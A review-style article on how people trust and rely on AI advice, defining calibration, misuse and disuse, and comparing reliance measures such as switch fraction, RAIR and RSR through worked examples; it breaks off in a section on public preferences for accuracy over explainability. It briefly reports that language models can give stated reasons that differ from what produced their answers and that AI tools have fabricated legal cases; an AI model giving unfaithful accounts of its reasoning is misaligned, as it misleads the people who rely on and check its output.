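# Simplicity, explanations and narrower scope: how they affect trust in AI systems and reliance on them

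## Trust, reliance, and what simple, explainable and narrow mean

People who work with an AI system have to decide how closely to follow its output. Psychologists and engineers study this decision in terms of trust and reliance. Designers have tried to make it easier by building models simple enough for users to understand, attaching explanations to models that are too complex for that, or restricting a system to fewer tasks. Many people expect users to trust such systems more than capable but opaque ones, and to make better decisions with them. That expectation combines several concepts that need separate definitions.

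Suppose a clinic wants a tool for deciding which patients with chest pain to send on to hospital. One candidate is a risk score: the doctor asks five questions, adds up the points and refers everyone above a cut-off. The other is a neural network, a model with a great many numerical settings that come out of training on past cases. It takes the whole patient record as input and puts out a single probability. Say that the score gives the right answer for 80 patients in 100 and the network for 88. (Researchers dispute whether simple models have to be less accurate; the example just assumes a gap.)

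Whether the doctors like the tool, whether the clinic buys and keeps it, and whether the doctors follow it from patient to patient are separate questions, and none of them settles whether more patients end up in the right place. Suppose the clinic buys the network, which is right about 88 of every 100 patients, and the doctors overrule it for 20 of them. If the network was right about 16 of those 20, the doctors turn 16 right answers into wrong ones and correct only 4, which leaves 76 patients in the right place. Always following the cruder score would have put 80 in the right place, and overruling the network only for the 12 patients it got wrong would have put all 100 there.

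The arithmetic assumes that somebody can later establish the right answer for each patient. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) questions that assumption with an invented case. A hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming, and a decision tool recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker followed correct advice, but path length was only part of what they needed to weigh. Benk and Sokol conclude that the usual framework suits problems with settled goals and options, and that researchers have applied it well beyond them. They present no data, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant. The framework works well enough for a referral with a checkable diagnosis, but less well for a patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable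 one.

### Trust, reliance and adoption

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated machinery, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system outputs or does. Adoption is the choice to start using a system or to go on using it. The clinic adopts the network once and perhaps reconsiders every year, while its doctors decide many times a day whether to rely on it.

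Some earlier writers defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is an intention, and others defined it as the act of doing so. Lee and See object that such definitions mix the effects of trust with those of workload or self-confidence. In their model, beliefs about a system influence trust. Trust then combines with other attitudes (how risky the situation seems, how much effort the system takes to engage, and how good the person thinks they are at the task) to form an intention to rely on the system. Whether the person acts on that intention depends on the circumstances.

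So a person can trust a system and not use it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. A doctor might trust the network but not use it because entering the record takes ten minutes.

People can also rely on a system they don't much trust. Lee and See report research from 1994 in which people relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A driver lost in an unfamiliar city may well follow directions they don't much trust because they have nothing better to use.

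What people say about automation can also be a poor guide to how they use it. Lee and See cite a 2002 study in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but neglected the automated aids more. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others caught 18.7%, which is the opposite of what the scale would lead one to predict. This result comes from only one condition of the experiment, in which the automation's reliability stayed constant.

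### Misuse, disuse and calibration

The terms for misplaced reliance come from human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect or underuse of it "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the people who have to work with the result. When a system gives advice, overreliance means accepting wrong advice and underreliance means rejecting right advice.

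Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Disuse can stem from a system's real flaws rather than from stubbornness. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and trace many of these to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches every fault and sounds falsely on only 1% of normal checks. If 10 checks in 10,000 involve a real fault, the alarm sounds for those 10 and for about 100 others. About ten in eleven alarms are then false, so an operator who begins to ignore them is responding to a real problem, even though the device has low error rates.

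Designers therefore have little reason to maximize trust. Lee and See advise: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They describe three aspects of how well trust fits a system.

**Calibration** is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. If the clinic's network is right 88% of the time and a doctor expects about that, her trust is calibrated. If she expects 99%, she trusts it too much, and if she expects 60%, she trusts it too little.

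**Resolution** is how much a person's trust changes with differences in capability. Suppose a doctor uses three tools that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and her confidence in them is 73%, 75% and 77%. Her average confidence equals their average accuracy, so she looks well calibrated, but she will follow the worst tool almost as readily as the best.

**Specificity** describes which parts of a system, and which moments, a person's trust applies to. When functional specificity is high, a person trusts one function of a system and doubts another. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, applies this to lawyers, who under their professional rules should check AI output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. To do that, a lawyer has to know the tool's strengths and weaknesses. She might let a language model tidy her prose but look up every case it cites. People seem able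 to make such distinctions, at least between separate pieces of machinery. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to time. If the hospital laboratory changes its equipment and the network's accuracy drops, a doctor whose trust has high temporal specificity becomes warier within days. A colleague may go on trusting the network all summer on the strength of its record. Lee and See report a time-series analysis in which a first-order differential equation could account for how trust changed. The simplest equation of that type is

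$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{\tau}$$

where $T$ is trust, $C$ is the system's current capability on the same scale, and $\tau$ is the time constant. The wider the gap between trust and capability, the faster trust moves; the larger $\tau$ is, the longer it lags behind. The model that the researchers actually fitted accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. Trust, in other words, has inertia, and a measurement taken just after a failure will differ from one taken a week later.

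Calibrated reliance, which many papers call appropriate reliance, means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. It is the behavioural counterpart of calibrated trust. According to Williams, researchers measure it by counting how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, but Benk and Sokol point out that researchers measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users agree with the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, notes that much research still asks people for one overall trust rating, although calibration depends on how trust compares with the system's capability and changes as people learn. An average rating of 5 out of 7 could be too high or too low, depending on how capable the system is.

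For trust to count as warranted, the system's trustworthiness must also cause it, a condition Benk and Sokol take from earlier work. A doctor who trusts the network because of its handsome interface may happen to trust it the right amount, but her trust wouldn't fall if the network got worse.

### Simple, explained and narrow are different properties

A simple model, such as an average or a two-factor formula, is one whose whole procedure a typical user could follow. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose procedure users cannot see or could not follow. Transparency means showing users how a model works, whether it is simple or complex. An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output. Scope is the range of tasks a system will attempt.

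Each property can occur without the others:

- A forecasting service accepts any series of numbers (sales, rainfall, exam results), returns the average of the last five, and keeps the method secret. The model is about as simple as a model can be, and its customers have no way of knowing that. Its scope is wide.
- A general-purpose language model gives reasons along with each answer. It comes with explanations, but no user could follow its computation, and it will attempt nearly anything.
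- A chess engine that evaluates positions with a large neural network plays chess and does nothing else. Its scope could hardly be narrower. It gives a move and no reasons, and even a grandmaster may be at a loss to say why it chose that move.

The clinic's two candidates, by contrast, are both narrow, but they differ in both simplicity and transparency. If the doctors trusted the score more, nobody could tell from this comparison whether that was because its procedure has only five questions or because they could see the procedure.

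The literature does not always distinguish simplicity from explainability. In *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, Eigner and Händler (2024) adopt a definition that counts a system as explainable if it is interpretable by itself or comes with an interpretable and faithful explanation. The first half describes a simple model, and the second describes an opaque model with an added explanation, which can be wrong. Eigner and Händler distinguish how well a person can understand an explanation from its fidelity, meaning how accurately it describes what the model did. They warn that the reasons a language model gives for its answers may differ from what produced them. The five-question score does not have this problem because the written procedure is the one used to calculate the score.

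Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the system does, and its record), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Simplicity and explanations bear mostly on process, while narrow scope bears more on purpose, which is a reason to expect them to affect trust differently. Narrow scope can also affect people before they have seen the system perform. Lee and See mention research in which people rated the content of a television set that showed only news above that of a set that showed a variety of programmes.

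### The chain of assumptions

The common expectation is that people who understand a system will trust it, that those who trust it will adopt it, and that those who adopt it will make better decisions. Eigner and Händler infer from the literature that users with a clearer understanding of a language model are "more likely to trust the outcomes", and that transparency can lead to better decisions. Lee and See link trust to use, observing that people are unlikely to use a system they do not trust. They also suggest simplifying algorithms to make them easier to understand, and say that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice because people can judge it more accurately. Writing in 2004, they left that trade-off for further investigation.

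Understanding a system does not necessarily lead people to trust it. According to Lee and See, operators tend to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and it seems capable of achieving the operators' goals. The short form of the chain leaves out the second condition. A doctor who fully understands the five-question score may trust it less because she can see that none of the questions concerns the patient's kidneys. People also come to trust systems they do not understand at all. In a survey of more than 1,400 people cited by Lee and See, a website's credibility depended heavily on things like its response speed, a physical address and photographs of the organisation.

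The obstacles already described, including time, effort and a person's confidence in their own skill, can keep people who trust a system from adopting it. Use can also lead to trust. Lee and See argue that in most cases people have to rely on automation before their trust in it can grow, because they observe it by using it. If a hospital requires its doctors to use the network for a year, they may come to trust it. A survey at the end of that year would show that trust and use go together, but not which came first.

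The last link, from adoption to better decisions, has the most at stake. Lee and See review experiments in which people with several tasks relied on automation, became less watchful because it was highly reliable, and got worse at noticing its failures, while people whose only job was to watch it caught nearly all of them. The problem persisted with experienced pilots and infrequent faults.

Williams cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and organisation-wide use reached roughly 40% in 2026. Nearly half of the law-firm respondents reported having no AI policy. A public database lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI-fabricated material, such as non-existent cases. The database doesn't record how often the tools are used, so it can't give an error rate, but it shows that many people adopted these tools, followed their output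 and were worse off as a result.

A careful lawyer can check a fabricated case because it appears in the draft. Williams contrasts this with errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. Nothing in the text points to the omission, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research that the tool was meant to do. An explanation of what the draft contains would not help her much in finding it.

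## How calibrated reliance is measured

To find out whether doctors follow the chest-pain network on the right patients, a researcher needs to know the network's recommendation, what was wrong with the patient, and what the doctor would have done on her own. Hospital records usually include the recommendation and the eventual diagnosis, but they don't include the doctor's unaided judgement unless someone asked for it before the recommendation appeared. Methods of measuring reliance differ largely in whether researchers collect that judgement.

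### Answering before and after the advice

Researchers usually ask by means of a procedure borrowed from the study of human advice, the judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes the decision and answers for it, while the "advisor" only recommends. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use it with an AI as the advisor:

1. The participant sees the case without any AI output and gives a first answer.
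2. The AI's advice appears, with or without an explanation.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which may be the same as before.

In the experiment, people read a hotel review as plain text, judged whether it was genuine or fake, and rated their confidence. Then they saw the AI's answer and could change their judgement and rating.

The alternative is to show the case and the advice together and record a single answer. This is closer to how a lot of software works. A doctor who opens a patient's record, for example, may find the network's probability already at the top. But if she follows the recommendation, nobody can tell whether it changed her mind or matched what she already thought. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference also matters ethically. A physician who gives up a correct cancer diagnosis because of an AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed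 the cancer anyway.

When participants see the AI's advice at once, researchers can still measure its effect on average accuracy by randomly assigning other participants to work without the AI. But they can't tell which individual decisions the advice changed.

Asking people for a first answer may alter the behaviour that the researcher wants to observe. Someone who has committed to an answer may have thought harder about the case, or may be reluctant to back down. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and compared those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction with those who saw it first. They found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, using a finer measure, explained below. People who answered first came closer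 to the best overall amount of reliance, but were slightly worse at picking the cases on which to rely. People in a judge-advisor experiment may well, therefore, come closer to the right amount of reliance than they would at work.

### Two users who agree with the AI equally often

The measures are easier to compare with an invented example in which a person and an AI separately make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions. The person is right in 70 and the AI in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are therefore right in 56 cases (0.7 × 0.8 × 100), only the AI in 24, only the person in 14, and neither in 6.

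Users A and B start from those first answers, and neither changes an answer that matches the AI's. User A switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 24 cases where only the AI is right and in 7 of the 14 where only the user is right. User B switches in all 24 of the former and 1 of the latter. User A finishes with 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 right answers and User B with 56 + 24 + 13 = 93.

| Measure | User A | User B |
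|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 81% | 93% |
| Agreement rate | 87% | 87% |
| Switch fraction | 25 of 38 (66%) | 25 of 38 (66%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Right advice rejected | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| RAIR | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.93 |

### Questionnaires, agreement and switching

**Trust questionnaires** are cheap to run and don't require knowing the right answers to the task. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "I think I can trust the AI." In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed a six-item scale for language models with 1,000 respondents in the United States. The answers fell into two related components, which they named closeness with language models and reliance on them. The reliance component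 measures agreement with statements rather than observed behaviour.

Wording is also a problem. One of the eight items De Duro and colleagues started with was "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", which combines trust with a refusal to defer. They suspect that people may have responded only to the opening clause.

Trust scores predict reliance only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with the tendency to follow the AI's advice, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw explanations followed correct advice more often than people who didn't, yet the two groups' average trust was nearly the same (4.40 and 4.45). A low trust score can also accompany careful use. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding* who used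 the underlying evidence tended to report less trust, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

**Agreement rate** is the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Both users in the example agree with the AI 87 times, although one makes 19 errors and the other 7. In 62 of those 87 cases, the user's answer already matched the AI's before the AI gave advice (both were right in 56 and wrong in 6).

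**Switch fraction** is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. It excludes those 62 cases, and researchers can compute it only if people answer before seeing the advice. It measures the influence of the advice much more closely, but it doesn't depend on whether the advice was correct. Users A and B again have the same switch fraction, 25 of 38.

**Weight on advice** does the same job for numerical estimates:

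$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who values a house at £200,000, sees an AI's estimate of £300,000 and settles on £250,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero, and it is erratic when the two are very close. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this is the only common measure of how far people follow advice that extends to answers that aren't discrete.

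A weight of 0.5 is neither good nor bad in itself. If the errors of the person and the AI are independent and neither leans systematically high or low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_{AI}^2}$$

where $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_{AI}$ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's and the AI's errors. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. When the AI's typical error is half the person's, it is 0.8, and the person at 0.5 is underrelying. An experiment that reports only the average weight shows how much people moved, and the reader still has to find out how accurate each side was.

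### Rates of overreliance and underreliance

Researchers who know the right answers can sort the AI's advice into right and wrong. In their simplest form, the overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a user accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice that the user rejects. These rates distinguish User A, who accepts 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, from User B, who accepts 7.

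However, 6 of User B's 7 are cases that User B had also got wrong alone, so calling them overreliance attributes to the advice errors that User B had already made. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of such experiments, defines overreliance more narrowly, as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. By that definition, User A's rate is 7 of 38, or 18%. Dividing the same 7 by the 14 cases in which User A was right and the AI wrong gives 50%. With the 65% in the table, that makes three overreliance rates for one person's behaviour, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a published rate.

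Combining right acceptances and right rejections into one score causes a different problem, because people can raise the score just by following a mostly accurate AI more often, whether its advice is right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and the paper found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

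Schemmer and colleagues therefore keep two numbers apart and count only cases in which the advice could have changed the outcome. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

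$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong}}$$

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. User A has a RAIR of 18/24 = 0.75 and an RSR of 7/14 = 0.50, while User B has a RAIR of 1.00 and an RSR of 0.93.

A design change can move RAIR and RSR in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that point to features of the case, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for the RAIR difference runs from 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points), but a single score could have hidden the two effects by averaging them.

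### What final accuracy is made of

RAIR and RSR connect directly to the thing that a clinic cares about. Let $b$ be the share of cases in which the person and the AI are both right at first, $a$ the share in which only the AI is right, and $p$ the share in which only the person is right. If people keep any answer that the AI confirms, every case in $b$ ends up right, and so does a fraction RAIR of $a$ and a fraction RSR of $p$. Cases that both got wrong stay wrong. Hence

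$$\text{final accuracy} = b + \text{RAIR} \times a + \text{RSR} \times p$$

For User A this gives 0.56 + 0.75 × 0.24 + 0.50 × 0.14 = 0.81.

The assumption about confirmed answers can fail. People occasionally abandon a right answer that the AI has confirmed, and in a multiple-choice task a person may respond to wrong advice by switching from a wrong answer to the right one. Schemmer and colleagues exclude both kinds of case from their measure because they consider the second to be collaboration rather than reliance. If these cases are common, the formula needs a term for each kind.

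The AI alone would have scored $b + a$. Subtracting that from the final accuracy shows how much a person adds to the AI:

$$\text{RSR} \times p - (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times a$$

This measure is the share of AI errors that the person corrects minus the share of right AI answers that they reject. User A corrects 7 errors and rejects 6 right answers, so they beat the AI by one point.

That one point depends on the AI being right 80% of the time. Suppose a better model replaces it, right 90% of the time and still with independent errors, and User A behaves as before. Now $b$ is 0.63, $a$ is 0.27 and $p$ is 0.07, so the final accuracy is 86.75%. User A does better than before, but falls more than three percentage points short of the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The same behavior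 therefore meets their criterion with the weaker model but not with the stronger one.

Researchers routinely choose how often the AI errs in an experiment, and the same formula can estimate how participants would do at a different error rate. The model in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half, which gave them plenty of wrong advice to study. Participants without explanations were right in roughly 55% of cases on their own, and had a RAIR of about 0.30 and an RSR of about 0.72. If they had behaved the same way on an ordinary run of reviews, with the model 86% accurate and its errors independent of theirs, they would have been right about 64% of the time, some 22 points less than if they had always followed the model. But people who see fewer errors may switch to the AI's answer more often, so the estimate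 may not hold.

### How much people follow, and on which cases

Guo and colleagues object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) does not separate two abilities. One is knowing how good the AI is in general, and the other is judging, from what is visible in a particular case, whether the AI can be trusted in that case. A person can fail at either, and the two failures have different remedies.

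Their framework treats every disagreement as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own first answer and the AI's. The *reliance level* is the probability of choosing the AI's, given that the two differ. It is the switch fraction under another name, and both users in the example have a level of 25/38. Guo and colleagues then calculate four scores:

- The **baseline** $R_\varnothing$ is the better of always following the AI and always following the person.
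- The **benchmark** $R$ is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, and picks whichever is more likely to pay off.
- The **mis-reliant benchmark** $R^m$ is what that rational decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. She ranks the disagreements by the AI's advantage over the person and follows the AI from the top of the list until the quota is used up.
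- The **actual score** $B$ is what the real person achieved.

The gap $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$ is the most that combining the two sources could add. The shortfall of the real person then splits into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

If the cases in the example contain enough information for a perfect reasoner to tell who is right in every disagreement, she would follow the AI in exactly 24 of the 38 disagreements and score 94. The baseline is 80, so $\Delta$ is 14. Both users followed the AI 25 times, once too often. A perfect reasoner who had to follow the AI 25 times would score 93, so each user has a reliance loss of 1/14, or 7%. User B scored 93 and has no discrimination loss. User A scored 81 and has a discrimination loss of 12/14, or 86%. Trusting the AI a little less would hardly help User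 A, who needs a way to recognise the cases in which the AI is wrong.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that people relied on the AI too much when it gave explanations. The reanalysis found that people relied on it more than was optimal on average in every condition, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the gap between their performance and the optimum came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

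In another reanalysed experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), the AI was so much better than the participants that nearly all of them would have done better by always following it. Such an experiment can't show much about whether people add anything to an AI, because they have so little to add.

Measuring loss in points scored also avoids treating harmless deviations as a problem. If the person and the AI were both guessing, any reliance level from 0% to 100% would give the same expected score, so distance from the "right" level wouldn't matter.

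The framework has limits, most of which Guo and colleagues acknowledge. It covers a choice between two answers but not yet a compromise between them, such as £250,000. Discrimination loss doesn't show whether a person misjudged the AI or their own ability. An intervention that reduces one kind of loss will probably also affect the other.

### Sensible decisions that turn out badly

Most of these rates score a decision by its outcome, which can be unfair. Suppose a doctor knows that, for a certain kind of patient, she is right about 70% of the time and the network about 88%. The two disagree over a patient of this kind with no unusual features, she defers to the network, and it is wrong. Her RSR falls, although she would be right to defer again with the next similar patient.

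In the 100 decisions, the AI is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements. If a person couldn't tell these disagreements apart, their best policy would be to follow the AI in all of them, which would give 80 right answers overall and an RSR of zero. Someone who tossed a coin over each disagreement would seem better balanced, with an expected RSR of 0.50, but would get only 75 right answers on average.

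Schemmer and colleagues concede part of this. They distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which leave a pattern that people could learn to spot. They accept that if all of the AI's errors were random, people should follow either the AI or their own judgment, whichever is better on average. They therefore treat a perfect score on both RAIR and RSR as a theoretical goal.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual standard outcome-graded reliance and recommends strategy-graded reliance, which judges a person's policy by its expected results. In its example, two people, Avery and Blake, sort images into 1,000 classes and can tell perfectly when the AI is right. Both accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones, so both rely on it almost perfectly by the outcome-graded standard. Yet Avery's strategy has an expected accuracy of 82% and Blake's 55%. Since both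 accept the AI's right answers, the whole difference must come from what they answer after rejecting its wrong ones, which the outcome-graded standard doesn't measure.

Guo and colleagues' benchmark is a detailed version of the strategy-graded standard. If nothing distinguishes the 38 disagreements, the benchmark is 80 and the appropriate reliance level is 100%. A person who always defers then loses nothing, however many individual cases go wrong.

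It is hard to estimate what a rational person could have known when every case is a different text, because no two texts carry the same information and the data can't show how often the AI is right on texts like a given one. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate. For the upper one, they assume that each text reveals which of the two recommendations was right. For the lower one, they group similar cases and estimate what could be learned from the groups. The upper estimate is about as harsh as outcome grading, since it treats every wrong choice between the recommendations as avoidable. They used it for their main results and report that the conclusions also held with the grouped cases.

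Whether User A's score of 81 is good depends on the benchmark. It is poor if 94 was attainable and excellent if the limit was 82. User B scored 93, so the limit was probably high, provided that B had the same information and wasn't just lucky.

### Three definitions in 22 experiments

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments on appropriate reliance and kept 22 of the 729 results, all peer-reviewed studies that measured it through behaviour. These studies define appropriate reliance in three ways. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only whether the final answer was right given the advice. Ten take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two take a dominance view, developed by Cabitza and colleagues (2023) and used mostly where stakes are high, as in medicine. This view concerns the power that a technology exerts over its users,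 and classifies each case by whether the result was beneficial or detrimental.

The table sets out how each view labels the eight possible sequences, with the counts for users A and B.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance | 56 | 56 |
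| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted | detrimental underreliance | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted | detrimental reliance | 6 | 6 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial underreliance | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial overreliance | 18 | 24 |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance | 6 | 0 |
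| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance | 7 | 13 |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental overreliance | 7 | 1 |

When a person who is wrong switches to correct advice, this is appropriate or correct reliance under two of the views, but beneficial *over*reliance under the dominance view. A reader who compares overreliance across papers without checking the definitions could count this outcome, the best that advice can produce, as a fault.

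Researchers have converged more on procedure than on definitions. Twenty of the 22 studies recorded a first and a final answer from participants. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and only 8 underreliance. This fits the reviewers' complaint that researchers worry more about people who follow bad advice than about people who ignore good advice.

Twenty of the studies tested novices or online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. It is hard to say how far these results apply to doctors in the clinic. Most studies also measured one-off interactions, although trust takes time to adjust to what a system can do.

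The review counts seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which the effect was negative and six with no explicit effect. These counts are a weak measure of how well design ideas work, because some of the things studied were not meant to improve reliance. The positive group includes techniques that make people think before they accept advice, but the negative group includes difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI. The studies also measured success in different ways, which may explain part of the difference between the three groups.

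### Long answers and conversations

Nearly all of these measures are designed for an AI that gives one label or number per case. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this leaves out most of what people do with language models. They found few studies of reliance on such models, and those studies had mainly asked people to judge whether factual statements were true or false.

In ordinary use, advice may not arrive at a single moment. A user and a model may develop a plan together over several exchanges, and by the end the model may have influenced how the user frames the problem. The model's answer can also be partly right, and a user can accept its argument but reject its recommendation, or the reverse. Many people turn to a model because they have no answer yet, and RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without a user's first answer.

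Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacement measures. Researchers could measure how much a user's final text differs from the model's, by counting edits or by comparing the meaning of sentences and paragraphs. They could follow a conversation turn by turn to see whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. They could also record whether people open the sources a model cites.

Counting edits has the same flaw as the agreement rate. Suppose two lawyers each receive a 1,000-word draft containing one invented case. One deletes the 20-word citation and the other leaves it in, so their texts differ from the draft by 2% and 0%. A third lawyer who rewrites half the sentences for style but keeps the invented case would count as the least reliant of the three.

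Controlled studies with planted errors, another of the proposals, deal with this better. Because researchers put the errors there, they know which passages are wrong and can count how many of them a user removes and how many sound passages the user keeps. They could also plant omissions by deleting a controlling precedent from a good draft. Such a study still wouldn't show what each lawyer would have written without the model, but a comparison group working without it would show the average unaided result.

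Ibrahim and colleagues studied overreliance outside the laboratory using 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. Three language models classified each report, and an incident counted as overreliance only if all three agreed. Such a count can reveal kinds of harm that experiments miss, but it can't give a rate because people don't report when relying on an AI went well.

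Many requests to language models, such as those for career or relationship advice, have no agreed right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance in these cases by results, even if that means waiting weeks. They define overreliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome, and underreliance as missing an outcome that only the model's help would have brought about. This definition is open to the same objection as RSR, because someone who takes sound advice on preparing for an interview and then loses the job to a stronger candidate has overrelied by this standard. Guo and colleagues would compare the advice with what the person could have known at the time, but their method needs a score for every outcome, and there is no agreed way to score the outcomes of a career choice.

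## What people say they prefer: accuracy or understandability

Before any doctor can rely on the chest-pain network, the clinic has to choose it over the five-question score. With the figures assumed earlier, the score gives eight more wrong answers per 100 patients than the network, but anyone can follow its procedure. Several groups of researchers have asked members of the public to make choices like this, mostly in imagined situations. Much of this research assumes, as the clinic example does, that the more understandable system is less accurate.

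### Understanding as a free extra

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, run between 2019 and 2021, with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers told participants that an AI is "explainable" if it is possible to understand how it arrives at its decisions. That definition fits both a simple model and an opaque one with a good explanation attached, so we can't tell from the answers which kind participants had in mind.

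In the first study, 170 Americans each read about 20 real uses of AI and rated how important it was for the AI to be explainable, even if it was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not clearly differ between an AI that made the decision and one that only recommended a decision to a human.

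Nussberger and colleagues repeated the exercise with representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, using the word "understandable" instead. The average rating was 3.70 among Americans and 3.68 among Britons. In both countries, people rated understanding about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points more important where the AI allocated something scarce. Nearly all the uses that involved scarcity also had high stakes, so another experiment with 84 people varied the two separately in five situations, such as hiring and allocating vaccines. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49.

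Another 261 people rated the importance of explainability for AIs that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Their average rating dropped slightly as accuracy rose but was at least 3.72 at every level. If people wanted to understand an AI mainly to catch its mistakes, the ratings would probably have dropped much more as the error rate fell from 40% to 10%.

### Paying for it in accuracy

None of these ratings required people to give anything up. In two more studies, participants had to choose a point on a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Negative scores meant a preference for accuracy, and the average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative American sample of 1,344.

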